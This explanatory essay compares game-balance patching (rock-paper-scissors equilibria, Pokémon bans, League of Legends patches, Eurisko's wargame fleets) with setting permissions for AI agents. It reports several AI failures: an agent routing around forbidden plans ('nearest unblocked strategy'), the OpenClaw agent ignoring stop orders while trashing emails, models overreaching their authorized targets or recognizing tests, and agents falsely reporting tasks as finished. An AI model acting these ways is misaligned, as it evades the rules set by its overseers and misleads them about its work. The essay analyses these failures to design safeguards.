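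Kwak's safeguards would need some changes to suit agents. Advance notice is reasonable for routine changes, such as a new default or a new price. Advance notice of a security fix could be dangerous, because an attacker who learns on Monday that a company will block a technique on Friday has four days to use it. For security problems, the company or government could act first, then publish its reasons as soon as it is safe.

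An appeal could work similarly. The restriction would stay in place while an independent reviewer examined it, with a deadline of days. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch models on and off. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as the process is transparent and fair. A business whose agent loses a permission has a smaller version of the same problem. Giving it the right to have a person review the decision within a day or two would probably cost the AI company little.

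## How players and users adapt to new limits

Even after a company tests a limit and announces it fairly, it doesn't know what effect the limit will have, because people change their behavior in response. If an agent may no longer send email to outsiders, some users will look for another way to deliver their messages.

### A weaker rock that people play more

Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors, and the winner of each round takes 1 point from the loser. Sensible players use each option a third of the time. If the designers then nerf rock so that it takes only half a point from scissors, sensible players will use rock more, 40% of the time, although many people would expect them to use it less. Scissors now loses less to rock, so players use it more, and that discourages paper, the only option that beats rock.

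To check it, let *r*, *p* and *s* be the shares of rock, paper and scissors among all choices. The average score of each option is then:

- Rock: 0.5*s* − *p*
- Paper: *r* − *s*
- Scissors: *p* − 0.5*r*

An equilibrium is a mix that gives nobody a reason to switch. All three scores have to be equal, and they have to be zero because one player's gain is the other's loss. The second line then gives *r* = *s*, and the first gives *p* = 0.5*s*. Since the shares add up to 1,

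*s* + 0.5*s* + *s* = 1, so *s* = 40%.

Play therefore settles at 40% rock, 20% paper and 40% scissors. Rock is more popular than before the nerf, and paper has fallen from a third of plays to a fifth, even though the designers didn't change it.

Just after the nerf, while people still play each option a third of the time, scissors has the best score, so people switch to it. Paper loses to scissors, so people give up paper. But paper was the only option that beat rock, so rock recovers. Conversely, the archers in the three-unit game became less popular after a buff.

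More generally, if rock takes *x* points from scissors, rock and scissors each settle at 1/(2 + *x*), as long as *x* is above zero:

| Points rock takes from scissors | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 47.6% | 4.8% | 47.6% |
| −0.1 (rock now loses to scissors) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A designer who kept weakening rock because it was still popular would see it climb to almost half of all choices and then disappear.

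The result also depends on how much scissors loses to rock. If rock gains only half a point for beating scissors but scissors still loses a whole one, the equilibrium is 33.3% rock, 26.7% paper and 40% scissors. Rock's share then doesn't change, although the designers weakened it just as much.

An equilibrium shows where play could settle but not how long that would take, and real players may keep switching strategies to counter one another for a while. Real games also have too many options for equations like these, so researchers have tried simulating the players.

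### Working backward from a target

In *Metagame Autobalancing for Competitive Multiplayer Games*, Daniel Hernandez and colleagues describe a method in which the designer specifies how often each character should beat each of the others. A program then picks settings for the game, has AI players play many matches, compares the win rates with the target, and uses the difference to pick better settings.

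The first test used rock-paper-scissors, including a version with a weakened rock. The program found the right numbers to within 1% in 180 tries for the ordinary game and 160 for the weakened-rock version. This was an easy test, since the program could set the payoffs directly. The designer of a real game can change a character's health or speed but can't directly set its win rate.

The harder test was *Workshop Warfare*, a small game in which two robots fight on a five-by-five grid. One robot has a blowtorch, one a nail gun and one a saw. The program controlled 16 settings, such as health and damage, with about 67 trillion possible combinations. It tried 260 of them for each of two targets, one in which every matchup was even and one in which the robots beat each other in a circle:

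| Matchup | Even target | Found | Circular target | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw's wins against torch | 50% | 50% | 70% | 68% |
| Saw's wins against nail gun | 50% | 64% | 30% | 36% |
| Torch's wins against nail gun | 50% | 52% | 70% | 69% |

Hernandez and colleagues consider the circular result acceptable and the even one unsatisfactory. The even one looks worse still because sensible players would never choose the nail-gun robot, which loses to the saw and, narrowly, to the torch. In the circular version, the same kind of calculation as for rock-paper-scissors gives about 37% saw, 35% nail gun and 27% torch, close to a third each.

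These figures are rough because each win rate came from only 50 matches, giving it a margin of error of about 14 points. The search also kept the best-looking of 260 attempts, which favors lucky results. Each search took about 96 hours on ordinary computers, including one stretch of 40 hours with no improvement.

The program also came close to its targets in ways a designer might not like. In the even version, every robot died after one or two hits, so matches were very short. The saw's special ability lasted six ticks (the game's unit of time) but took only three to recharge, which made it almost permanent. The target covered only win rates, so it didn't penalize either result. The AI players were also an imperfect substitute for people, since they tended to attack hard at first and become very defensive later.

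### Predicting what happens after a ban

In *A Framework for Predicting the Impact of Game Balance Changes*, Akash Saravanan and Matthew Guzdial try to predict the metagame that a proposed change will produce, a task they call ABC-Meta ("analyzing balance changes on the metagame"). They tested their method on four cases in which Smogon banned a single Pokémon from a tier.

One part of their system builds teams, and another plays the battles. The team-builder favors Pokémon that were popular before the ban and have high total statistics. For the battles, they tried two AI players, which had estimated chances of 49% and 42% of beating a random human opponent. They wanted an average player because average players make up most of the metagame. The system took 8 to 14 hours to play 450,000 battles, representing three months.

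Saravanan and Guzdial then compared the 40 Pokémon that were most popular in the simulation with the 40 that were most popular among real players after the ban. As a baseline, they took the old list and simply crossed out the banned Pokémon:

| Banned Pokémon and tier | Correct in the simulation, out of 40 | Correct by crossing out |
|---|---|---|
| Kyurem, OverUsed | 39 | 38 |
| Aegislash, UnderUsed | 40 | 39 |
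| Blastoise, NeverUsed | 38 | 37 |
| Vanilluxe, PU | 37 | 37 |

Saravanan and Guzdial describe this as high accuracy, but the simulation beat the crossed-out list by only one Pokémon in three cases and tied it in the fourth. They had also used the Kyurem case to choose their team-building formula, so that result probably overstates the method's accuracy. When the system started without popularity data, it got only 12 to 15 of the 40 right.

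The simulation was much better than the baseline at estimating how far Pokémon would move in the popularity rankings on average, but it didn't predict which ones would rise and which would fall. The correlation between predicted and actual movements ranged from −0.15 to 0.19, and none of these values was distinguishable from zero. So the simulation didn't reliably predict what would take a banned Pokémon's place, which is what somebody deciding on a ban mostly wants to know.

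The four bans were also easy cases. Saravanan and Guzdial chose periods when the metagame was fairly stable and each ban removed only one Pokémon, so the old list was bound to be a good guide. Predictions are more useful when a change is large, and the method hasn't been tested on a large change.

### The Juggernaut patch

The same paper lists the "Juggernaut" patch for *League of Legends* as a large change that went badly, along with the change that led to Pokémon's Anything Goes tier. In August 2015 Riot reworked Garen, Darius, Skarner and Mordekaiser, four slow, tough champions that fight at close range. Riot Games' *Patch 5.16 notes* (2015) explain that champions in the same role had become too alike, and that people just pick the better of two champions that play the same way.

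Eight days later, Riot had to issue a hotfix because Skarner was stronger than almost any champion it had ever released and Darius was much weaker than the other three. Riot lowered Skarner's speed, damage and shield, and raised the base damage of one of Darius's main attacks from 100 to 160 at its highest rank. It traced Skarner's excess strength to additions it made late in development, after feedback from players on its public test server. Testing had made the problem worse, because testers' opinions about what a champion needs are a different kind of evidence from match results.

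Riot had set aside two more patches for adjustments before that year's World Championship. According to Riot Games' *Worlds 2015 champion diversity* (2015), Mordekaiser was still picked or banned in 98.6% of the tournament's 73 games. Teams banned him in all but five games, and he won all four games he appeared in. Four wins prove little, since an average champion would win four out of four 6% of the time, but the bans show how strong professionals thought he was. By the limits Riot published four years later, he would clearly have been overpowered.

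Yet teams played 74 different champions at the tournament, more than at any earlier World Championship. They adapted to Mordekaiser by banning him, and the rest of the game stayed varied. A designer would therefore call the patch a disaster or a success depending on whether they looked only at his presence or only at variety.

The patch is weaker evidence for chains of hidden effects than its reputation suggests, because with Skarner and Darius, Riot misjudged the direct strength of champions it had just changed.

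### Eurisko changes its fleet

Eurisko, a program by the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat, is a better example of a player adapting to new rules. In 1981 it entered a national tournament for a wargame in the *Traveller* series. Each player had a trillion credits to design a futuristic fleet, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat writes in *EURISKO* that nobody connected with the program had ever played the game.

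Eurisko designed fleets, simulated battles between them, and turned the differences between winners and losers into rules of thumb, such as choosing values that are nearly extreme. Most entrants in the tournament brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko won with 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armored and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical battle, it had 81 ships left against 15 after the first exchange of fire, and 46 against 1 after the fourth.

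The game's own designers had built a computer model and concluded from it that the best fleet was about 20 huge ships. Eurisko did better partly because it worked without any preset notion of a sensible fleet. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

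The organizers changed the rules to remove its best tricks. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, describes two of these changes, and his other paper describes the ban on repairs:

| Eurisko's trick | New rule |
|---|---|
| Keep a tiny ship that was almost impossible to hit, so the others could withdraw for repairs | No repairs |
| Use warships as the fuel ships that had to stay behind the lines, then swap them with damaged ships | Swaps take longer |
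| Build fighters that reached the battle without a carrier and then dropped the extra equipment | Illegal |

Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very fast, unarmored fleet. One new trick was a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it wouldn't slow the fleet down. Lenat thought the changes had opened more loopholes than they closed.

The organizers had announced the final rules only a week or so before the tournament. Lenat said in an interview quoted in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) that this would have been too little time in the first year, but that some of the lessons Eurisko had learned were general enough to work under the new rules. The rule changes had failed to block Eurisko's strategies, and Lenat said the organizers threatened to end the tournaments if it entered and won again, so he withdrew it.

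These accounts come mainly from Lenat, who also did much of the work. He checked the results about every 12 hours of computing time and removed bad rules of thumb, and he gave himself 60% of the credit. In 1981 a similar but less extreme fleet took second place, so people could find at least some of the same weaknesses.

### The nearest route left open

AI safety writers call a related problem "nearest unblocked strategy." The article of that name on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, describes a system that has settled on a harmful plan. When its programmers forbid that plan, the system switches to the most similar one that the new rule doesn't cover.

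In the article's example, programmers tell an AI to make people happy, and it plans to give them heroin. They forbid heroin, so it considers cocaine. They forbid every known drug, so it thinks about inventing a new one. They forbid it from drugging anyone by force, so it considers paying people to do that, and later running an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use.

Arbital lists three conditions for this to happen:

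- The system searches for whatever achieves its goal, so a plan similar to the forbidden one is likely to appeal to it for the same reasons.
- It has too many possible plans for anyone to list every close substitute. In tic-tac-toe, somebody could.
- The programmers can't state exactly what they want. In chess they can, because the rules define a win.

An office agent might meet all three. Suppose a company tells its agent to free up storage space but forbids it to delete files. The agent could overwrite old files with empty ones, or move them to a folder that empties itself every month. Arbital therefore recommends listing what a system may do instead of what it may not. For example, the company could let the agent only compress old files and report duplicates. Such a list is safer, but it also rules out good ideas that nobody thought to include.

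One commenter on the article objects that sensible engineers wouldn't build a system that pursues a goal at all costs and then patch it with exceptions, because such a design would fail for many other reasons too. The reply is that advanced systems may still end up searching for the best plan in some form. Neither side offers experimental evidence. The objection seems fair for a system whose only safeguard is a list of forbidden acts. But companies add narrow rules to agents after incidents, and the office agent can get around such a rule without having a sinister goal.

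When a rule blocks a plan, an optimizer takes the best one left, which is often similar to the old one because similar plans tend to work about equally well. For example, *World of Warcraft* guilds that lost their addons built new ones that players filled in by hand. But a new rule can also make a very different plan attractive. Eurisko's second fleet was fast and unarmored, almost the opposite of its slow, armored first fleet. A company that checks only the closest substitutes may therefore miss the one an agent will use.

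### When attackers switch models

The benefit of a limit is the harm people would have done by the blocked route, minus the harm they cause by whatever they do instead. Restricted play measures something very similar by taking one option away from a player who can still use all the others.

Suppose 100 criminals want to use an AI model to break into companies. Fifty would succeed with the strongest commercial model, and 35 with a free open model. If the commercial model's safeguards work perfectly and every criminal switches to the open model, the safeguards prevent 15 break-ins, not 50. If 20 of the criminals give up instead of switching, 28 of the other 80 succeed, and the safeguards prevent 22 break-ins.

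In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attackers were using cheap open models and resold access to other models. Safeguards may have pushed them to these options, but an attacker might also choose an open model just because it costs less. Resold access gets around identity checks just as buying a leveled-up *League of Legends* account gets around requirements for new players, because the person who passed the check isn't the one using the account.

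When a model is restricted, a security researcher whose employer forbids unapproved models may have no substitute and so lose everything the model could have done, while a criminal can switch to another model and lose only the difference between the two. This is an argument for giving defenders a quick way to get access, and for judging a limit's effect against the next best model available rather than against having no model.

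Limits still help when users can switch to substitutes, because a weaker model fails more often and finding a reseller takes time and money. But the benefit shrinks as the substitutes improve, so a limit that prevents 15 break-ins this year may prevent fewer next year, even if nobody finds a way around it.

### Rehearsing a permission change

A company could test a new permission on simulated users and agents before applying it to real ones. None of the game studies examines this, but they suggest what such a test could show.

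Suppose a company's agents send 1,000 emails a week to outsiders, 20 of which they shouldn't send. The company plans to require approval for each one and expects reviewers to catch half of the bad ones. Users could respond by having their agents share documents through links, which need no approval:

| What happens | Bad links | Bad emails that get through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new limit | 0 | 20 | 20 |
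| Approval, and nobody adapts | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 40% of messages move to links | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| The same, and tired reviewers catch only a quarter | 8 | 9 | 17 |

The limit looks as if it would halve the problem, but in the last row it removes only 15% of it.

A rehearsal might well reveal the links if the simulated users want to save time and the agents have all the tools real agents have. It would need to run for several rounds, with users and agents changing their behavior in response to earlier results. Someone who stopped the rock-paper-scissors example after the first round would see a surge in scissors but miss rock's recovery.

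A simulation would be much worse at predicting that 40% of messages would move. That figure depends on how much real people dislike approval requests, but programmers choose how much simulated users dislike them. Fatigue raises a similar problem. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the session went on. A simulation without fatigue would miss this decline, and one with fatigue would mostly repeat its programmers' assumption about it.

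The company could test its simulation by giving it data from before an earlier permission change and checking how well it predicts what happened next. It should compare the result with a very simple forecast, such as "the blocked action stops and everything else stays the same". The Pokémon simulation barely beat a forecast of this kind, so its 39 out of 40 is far less impressive than it looks on its own. The company should also check whether the simulation predicts which actions rise and fall, as well as how much changes overall.

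A more useful rehearsal may be to give an agent the new rules in a test environment and reward it for getting around them, as Eurisko did with its fleets. If the agent finds a loophole that also exists in the real system, the company can close it before anybody uses it. The company learns much less if the agent finds none, since a stronger agent or an employee may still find one.

People would have to check the results, because an agent can exploit the scoring as easily as the rules. Johnson reports that one of Eurisko's own rules of thumb seemed extremely valuable until Lenat saw that it only looked for the most highly rated discoveries and listed itself as their creator.

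After releasing the change, the company should count possible substitutes as well as the action it limited. If outside emails fall by 400 a week and shared links rise by 400, the limit has mostly moved the problem from emails to links, but a company that counts only emails would record a success.

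## Where the comparison between games and AI agents holds and fails

A game studio releases a change, watches what happens and corrects its mistakes in the next patch. A company could set its agents' permissions the same way if five premises were true:

1. Agents fail often enough for the company to count the failures.
2. Each failure is cheap, and somebody can undo it.
3. Whoever sets a limit controls every copy of the agent and the rules around it.
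4. The agent doesn't shape the record that the company judges it by.
5. Companies want the same thing from their limits as game designers want from theirs.

A premise of the comparison between games and AI agents may hold for only some kinds of failure. For example, a shop's agent might ask needless questions every day and publish customers' card numbers once in many years. The shop could reduce the questions by trial and error, but that would be a terrible way to prevent leaks.

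### Are failures frequent enough to count?

Routine failures are. Suppose a company wants to know an agent's failure rate to within half its value, so that it can tell a rate of 20% from one of 10% or 30%. If the true rate is *p*, then two standard errors, 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), have to equal *p*/2, which gives

*n* = 16(1 − *p*)/*p*.

| True failure rate | Runs needed | Time at 20 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
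| 20% | 64 | 3 days |
| 2% | 784 | 6 weeks |
| 0.2% | 7,984 | 13 months |
| One in a million | 16 million | 2,200 years |

A shop can measure an overreach rate of 20%, close to the average in AuthorizationBench, in three days. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without overreach, or 400 years at the same pace.

Counting is also harder with agents than in games. A game records the result of every match, but somebody has to notice an agent's failure before anyone can count it. Mittal and colleagues began their survey by asking the 73 users to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific failure, and nobody mentioned excessive flattery. But when the researchers later described flattery to 16 of these users, 13 said they had experienced it.

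In the same survey, 5 of 17 people said an agent had bypassed a security control, and 1 of 14 said an agent had exposed private information. These failures may be rarer than flattery, or users may not see them.

Better models can make it harder to judge the effect of changing a limit, because they fail less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the released product, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a big improvement, but it leaves the company with no failures to compare when it next changes a limit.

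Even a large developer can't escape the problem by pooling all its users' runs. If its agent does a million tasks a day, it collects three million runs in three days, but somebody would have to check all of them. A failure with a rate of one in a million would also happen about once a day, so if each failure were a disaster, the company would learn about the risk only as the harm occurred.

Counting near misses is better because it takes far fewer trials. Suppose an agent tries to send out card numbers in fewer than one run in 1,000, and a filter misses fewer than one in 1,000 of those attempts. If the two errors are independent, card numbers get out in fewer than one run in a million. Confirming each rate takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, so 6,000 trials can replace the three million needed to test the combined rate directly. However, the company can then be only about 90% confident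 in the result, instead of 95%.

Multiplying the two error rates assumes that the errors are independent, which they may not be. An unusual file format might both confuse the agent and get past the filter, so the two errors would tend to happen together. Near misses are therefore useful for spotting trouble early, but they can't prove that a disaster is as rare as the multiplication suggests.

### Can anyone undo the damage?

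Even an embarrassing failure in a game usually does little harm. In the fighting game *For Honor*, a bug prevented opponents from parrying certain attacks, and players had complained about it for months. Kotaku reported that a player used the bug to win an official tournament. The losers had reason to complain, but everyone else could keep playing while they waited for a fix.

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had a worse experience with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in February 2026. After it had worked well on a small test inbox, she gave it access to her real one and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she agreed. The real inbox was so big that the software compacted the session, replacing the earlier conversation with a shorter version to make room. According to Yue's account, which Willison reproduces, the shorter version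 left out her instruction to wait.

The agent began moving old messages to the trash, except those on a list to keep. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that was hosting it.

Compaction may not be the whole explanation. Yue had already deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but she says in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that she may have missed something. According to SmarterArticles, when she later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. That reply is weak evidence, because a model can produce such an apology whether or not the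 instruction was still in its working memory when it acted.

The size of the loss is uncertain too. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, reports a loss of over 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted to delete" them. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so Yue may have been able to restore any she lost.

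So the case is less damaging to the premise than it first looks. The deletions were probably reversible, and the more serious faults were in how Yue's limits worked. Her rule existed only as text in a conversation that the software could shorten, and so did her orders to stop. A rule in separate software would have survived the shortening. The budget described earlier, with at most 20 saved-up deletions, would have stopped the agent after 20 messages however it interpreted her instructions.

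Companies can also make more failures reversible. In response to the incident, Conway's *Losing the Agent Game* recommends that agents' actions take effect in stages or after a delay, and that a second person approve anything irreversible, such as sending money or posting in public. The article is an opinion piece and does not test these measures, but the effect of each can be roughly estimated.

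A delay helps only if someone checks the agent's actions before it ends. Suppose an agent's outgoing emails wait in a queue that its owner checks every two hours. If each email waits 30 minutes, the owner sees about a quarter of them before they are sent. With a one-hour wait the owner sees about half, and with a two-hour wait, all of them. But every email then arrives two hours late, which is fine for a newsletter but too slow for arranging lunch.

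A staging copy lets the agent work on a duplicate, which replaces the original only after a person accepts it. In Yue's case, the agent could have labeled messages "delete?" without moving them. She could then have reviewed them and deleted them all with one click. Staging takes little effort for files, calendars and databases, which the user controls, but it can't undo an email that a stranger has already read.

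If an agent can take reversible steps without asking, the user only has to approve the irreversible ones. For example, if 380 of the 400 steps in sorting an inbox are reversible, the user has 20 decisions to make instead of 400. Having fewer requests probably helps the user read each one carefully, but doesn't guarantee it.

Together, these measures make the premise roughly true for work on the user's own data, but not for leaks, because private information such as a bank statement can't be made secret again once a stranger has seen it.

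### Who controls every copy?

When Riot Games weakens a champion, nobody can keep playing official matches with the old version. Players who dislike the change can switch to another game, but they can't take the stronger champion with them.

AI users can often run a model outside its developer's control. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that when a developer publishes a model's weights, other organizations can host and modify the model themselves. The developer can't later patch those copies or take them back.

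Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far such models trail the best closed ones. For each open model, Raschka finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a general index of ability. These were the gaps for the two leaders on December 3, 2026:

| Open model | Score | First closed model to match it | Gap when weights came out | Gap on December 3 |
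|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo (US) | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days | 177 days |

The last column grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so the gap at release is a fairer measure of how quickly open developers catch up. The gap at release has varied a lot. For example, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. On a different index, the research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

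These are gaps in general ability, and the gap in a particular dangerous skill could be wider or narrower. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. But if the pattern continues, a closed developer that restricts a new skill can expect an open model of similar overall ability within about two to six months. At the rate METR found, the length of task that models can handle does not quite double in three months.

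Price doesn't hold users back either. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Kimi at 55 and Opus at 58. Computing power is more of an obstacle. Moonshot AI, Kimi's developer, had to stop accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled the earlier Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its capacity. Most people can't run a model of that size at home, though they can pay somebody else to host it.

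The premise is therefore false for model developers, as attackers' ability to switch models already suggested. It seems much closer to true for the operator, the company or person who sets an agent to work. A shop that runs Kimi on its own servers still decides which email account the agent can use and how much money it can spend. Without a password or a payment card, even a model with no safeguards can't send the shop's email or spend its money. Smogon is in a similar position, since it controls its own formats but not the Pokémon games.

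The services that agents use, such as email providers and banks, can set limits as well:

| Who sets the limit | What the limit covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Every use of the models it hosts | Open models and competitors' models |
| Operator | Every agent that uses its accounts and tools | Agents that employees run on their own accounts |
| Email provider, bank or other service | Every request to that service, whichever model is behind it | Everything done elsewhere |

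A bank that limits automated payments to $500 a day doesn't need to know whether an agent runs on Claude or Kimi. But the bank can do little about a criminal who runs an open model on rented computers. The comparison with games therefore holds for an operator supervising its own agents but fails for a developer trying to prevent misuse everywhere.

### Does the agent shape its own record?

A turret in a game has no aims, and it shoots just as well when designers are watching. But players want to win tournaments, and they sometimes hide what they can do to help them win.

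Before The International 10, the richest *Dota 2* tournament, an interviewer asked Team Secret's captain, Clement "Puppey" Ivanov, whether the team had deliberately tried to enter it unnoticed. He conceded that there was some truth in this. Utama comments in *Puppey says Team Secret will save strategies for The International 10* that the more Puppey revealed beforehand, the harder it would be to win.

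*League of Legends* teams do the same. PC Gamer's *Looking back at the history of surprise picks in League of Legends* explains that a team planning a surprise can't show everything in practice matches, and that opponents also study players' public games for clues. Team Liquid was once saving a new player for a particular rival, but had to use him early after falling two games behind against a different team. It won that game and lost the next. Stadter, a Pokémon player, told Kotaku that an article about a strong team published just before an event can ruin a rival's chances, because people without a team of their own may copy that team.

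Game designers can tolerate this because a hidden strategy wins nothing until somebody uses it, which reveals it to everyone. After the player Inori beat the team TSM with the champion Rengar, TSM banned Rengar. It therefore makes sense for Riot to use professional picks and bans as evidence, since a team at the World Championship has little to gain by saving its best strategy for later.

The nearest equivalent of a practice match for AI agents is a test before release. Models increasingly recognize tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A model that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily behave differently during it, but companies can no longer assume that test results will match ordinary work.

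An agent can also distort its record in ordinary work, and we can see this without assuming anything about what it wants. Unlike a turret in a game, which can't edit its own damage total, many agents write the summaries that people use to judge them. About 10% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues found on Reddit were false reports of what an agent had done. One user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. In another case, a company judged a customer support agent by how quickly it resolved requests, and the agent marked them as resolved before customers confirmed that their problems were fixed.

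Companies should therefore take the record from somewhere the agent can't write to, such as the email server's own log or a customer's reply. They can also compare test results with a sample of real work. Suppose an agent overreaches in 2% of 1,000 tests and in 4% of 1,000 real tasks that somebody has checked. The gap is about 2.6 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The real tasks might just have been harder, but either way the company shouldn't rely on the 2% figure.

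The premise fails for records made up of test scores and agents' own reports, but it can be approximately true for records of independently checked work. Even a checked record may miss something, so the limits on the most harmful actions shouldn't depend on the record. For example, a $20 spending cap works equally well on an honest agent and on one with an undeserved reputation.

### Do the goals match?

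In a competitive game, every win is someone else's loss, so designers may weaken a character just because it is strong. Most work isn't like that. If an agent gets better at preparing tax returns, its users gain and there is no opponent who loses.

Suppose a company compares three agents on 1,000 tasks each:

| Agent | Tasks finished | Overreaches | Average harm per overreach | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
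| A | 950 | 10 | $20 | $200 |
| B | 700 | 40 | $20 | $800 |
| C | 950 | 2 | $5,000 | $10,000 |

The company should set limits according to expected harm, which is the chance of a failure multiplied by the damage it would do. It should therefore start with C, which overreaches least often but does the most damage. A designer who looked only at strength would weaken A and C and leave B alone, and one who counted overreaches would start with B.

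A count of overreaches doesn't show which ones caused harm. According to SmarterArticles, agents in AuthorizationBench overreached in 20.8% of runs where nothing obviously harmful followed and in 17.9% of runs where obvious harm followed. A company that treated all overreach alike would spend much of its effort on cases that did no obvious harm. Those cases are less urgent, though users may still object to them because people reasonably dislike an agent acting in their name without permission.

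Designers and companies also often have different targets. Riot wants a champion's win rate to be neither too high nor too low. Some agent settings have a sensible middle too, such as how often an agent asks for approval. But the target for leaked bank statements is zero, so leaks need no lower limit.

The goals of game balancing and agent permissions are closest where agents compete with one another. If thousands of people send agents to buy concert tickets, the fastest agents get the tickets and everyone else misses out, even if the winning agents behave well. A ticket seller might then want to slow all agents to the same speed, for much the same reason that DeepMind slowed AlphaStar. Similar problems arise in bargaining and online auctions. In these settings, strength can itself be unfair, and game balancing seems to apply almost unchanged.

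Money complicates the goals in both fields. A game studio needs people to keep playing, so it has a reason to fix a character that drives them away. A studio that sells new characters also has a reason to release them slightly too strong and weaken them once enough people have bought them. Outsiders would find it hard to prove that a studio did this deliberately, because an honest misjudgment would look the same.

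AI companies sell strength more openly than game companies do. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as the world's most intelligent and aligned model, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* offers the newer Astra for customers' "hardest projects". Such a company can lose customers with every limit that makes its model less useful, particularly when a competitor's model costs half as much. Riot can weaken a popular champion without losing players to a rival that offers the same champion at full strength.

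Commercial pressure can also favor stronger limits. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra's 0% result on its overreach test because customers want agents they can trust with their work. But customers see a needless question at once, and the survey suggested that severe failures are harder to notice. A company that follows its customers' complaints will therefore probably fix the questions first. It has even less financial reason to prevent harm to people who aren't its customers, such as a stranger who receives an agent's unwanted emails or a business that somebody attacks with its model.

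### Which failures suit balancing?

This table applies the five premises to eight kinds of failure, assuming the operator keeps its own logs and controls the agent's accounts and tools. "Goals match" means there is a middle amount to aim for, as with a champion's win rate.

| Kind of failure | Frequent enough to count | Cheap to undo | Limit covers every copy | Agent can't shape the record | Goals match |
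|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking needless questions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Running on without making progress | Yes | Yes, with a spending cap | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changing files outside the task | Yes | Yes, with a staging copy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sending messages or money without asking | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reporting unfinished work as finished | Only with independent checks | Usually | Yes | No | No |
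| Exposing private information | Seldom | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Helping a criminal break into a company | Seldom | No | No | No | Partly |
| A one-in-a-million disaster | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |

These ratings are judgments, and some are debatable. Continuing without making progress gets a "Yes" for goals because a strict time limit would also stop agents that were about to finish. Failing to stop was the most common complaint in the Reddit posts, at 15.4% of failures, while stopping too early made up 4.5%. Helping a criminal gets a "Partly" because defenders need many of the same skills.

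Changing an agent's permissions can move its mistake from one row to another. Yue's agent moved messages to the trash, a mistake much like changing files outside the task. If it had been able to delete them permanently, the same mistake would have belonged in the row for messages and money that nobody can get back.
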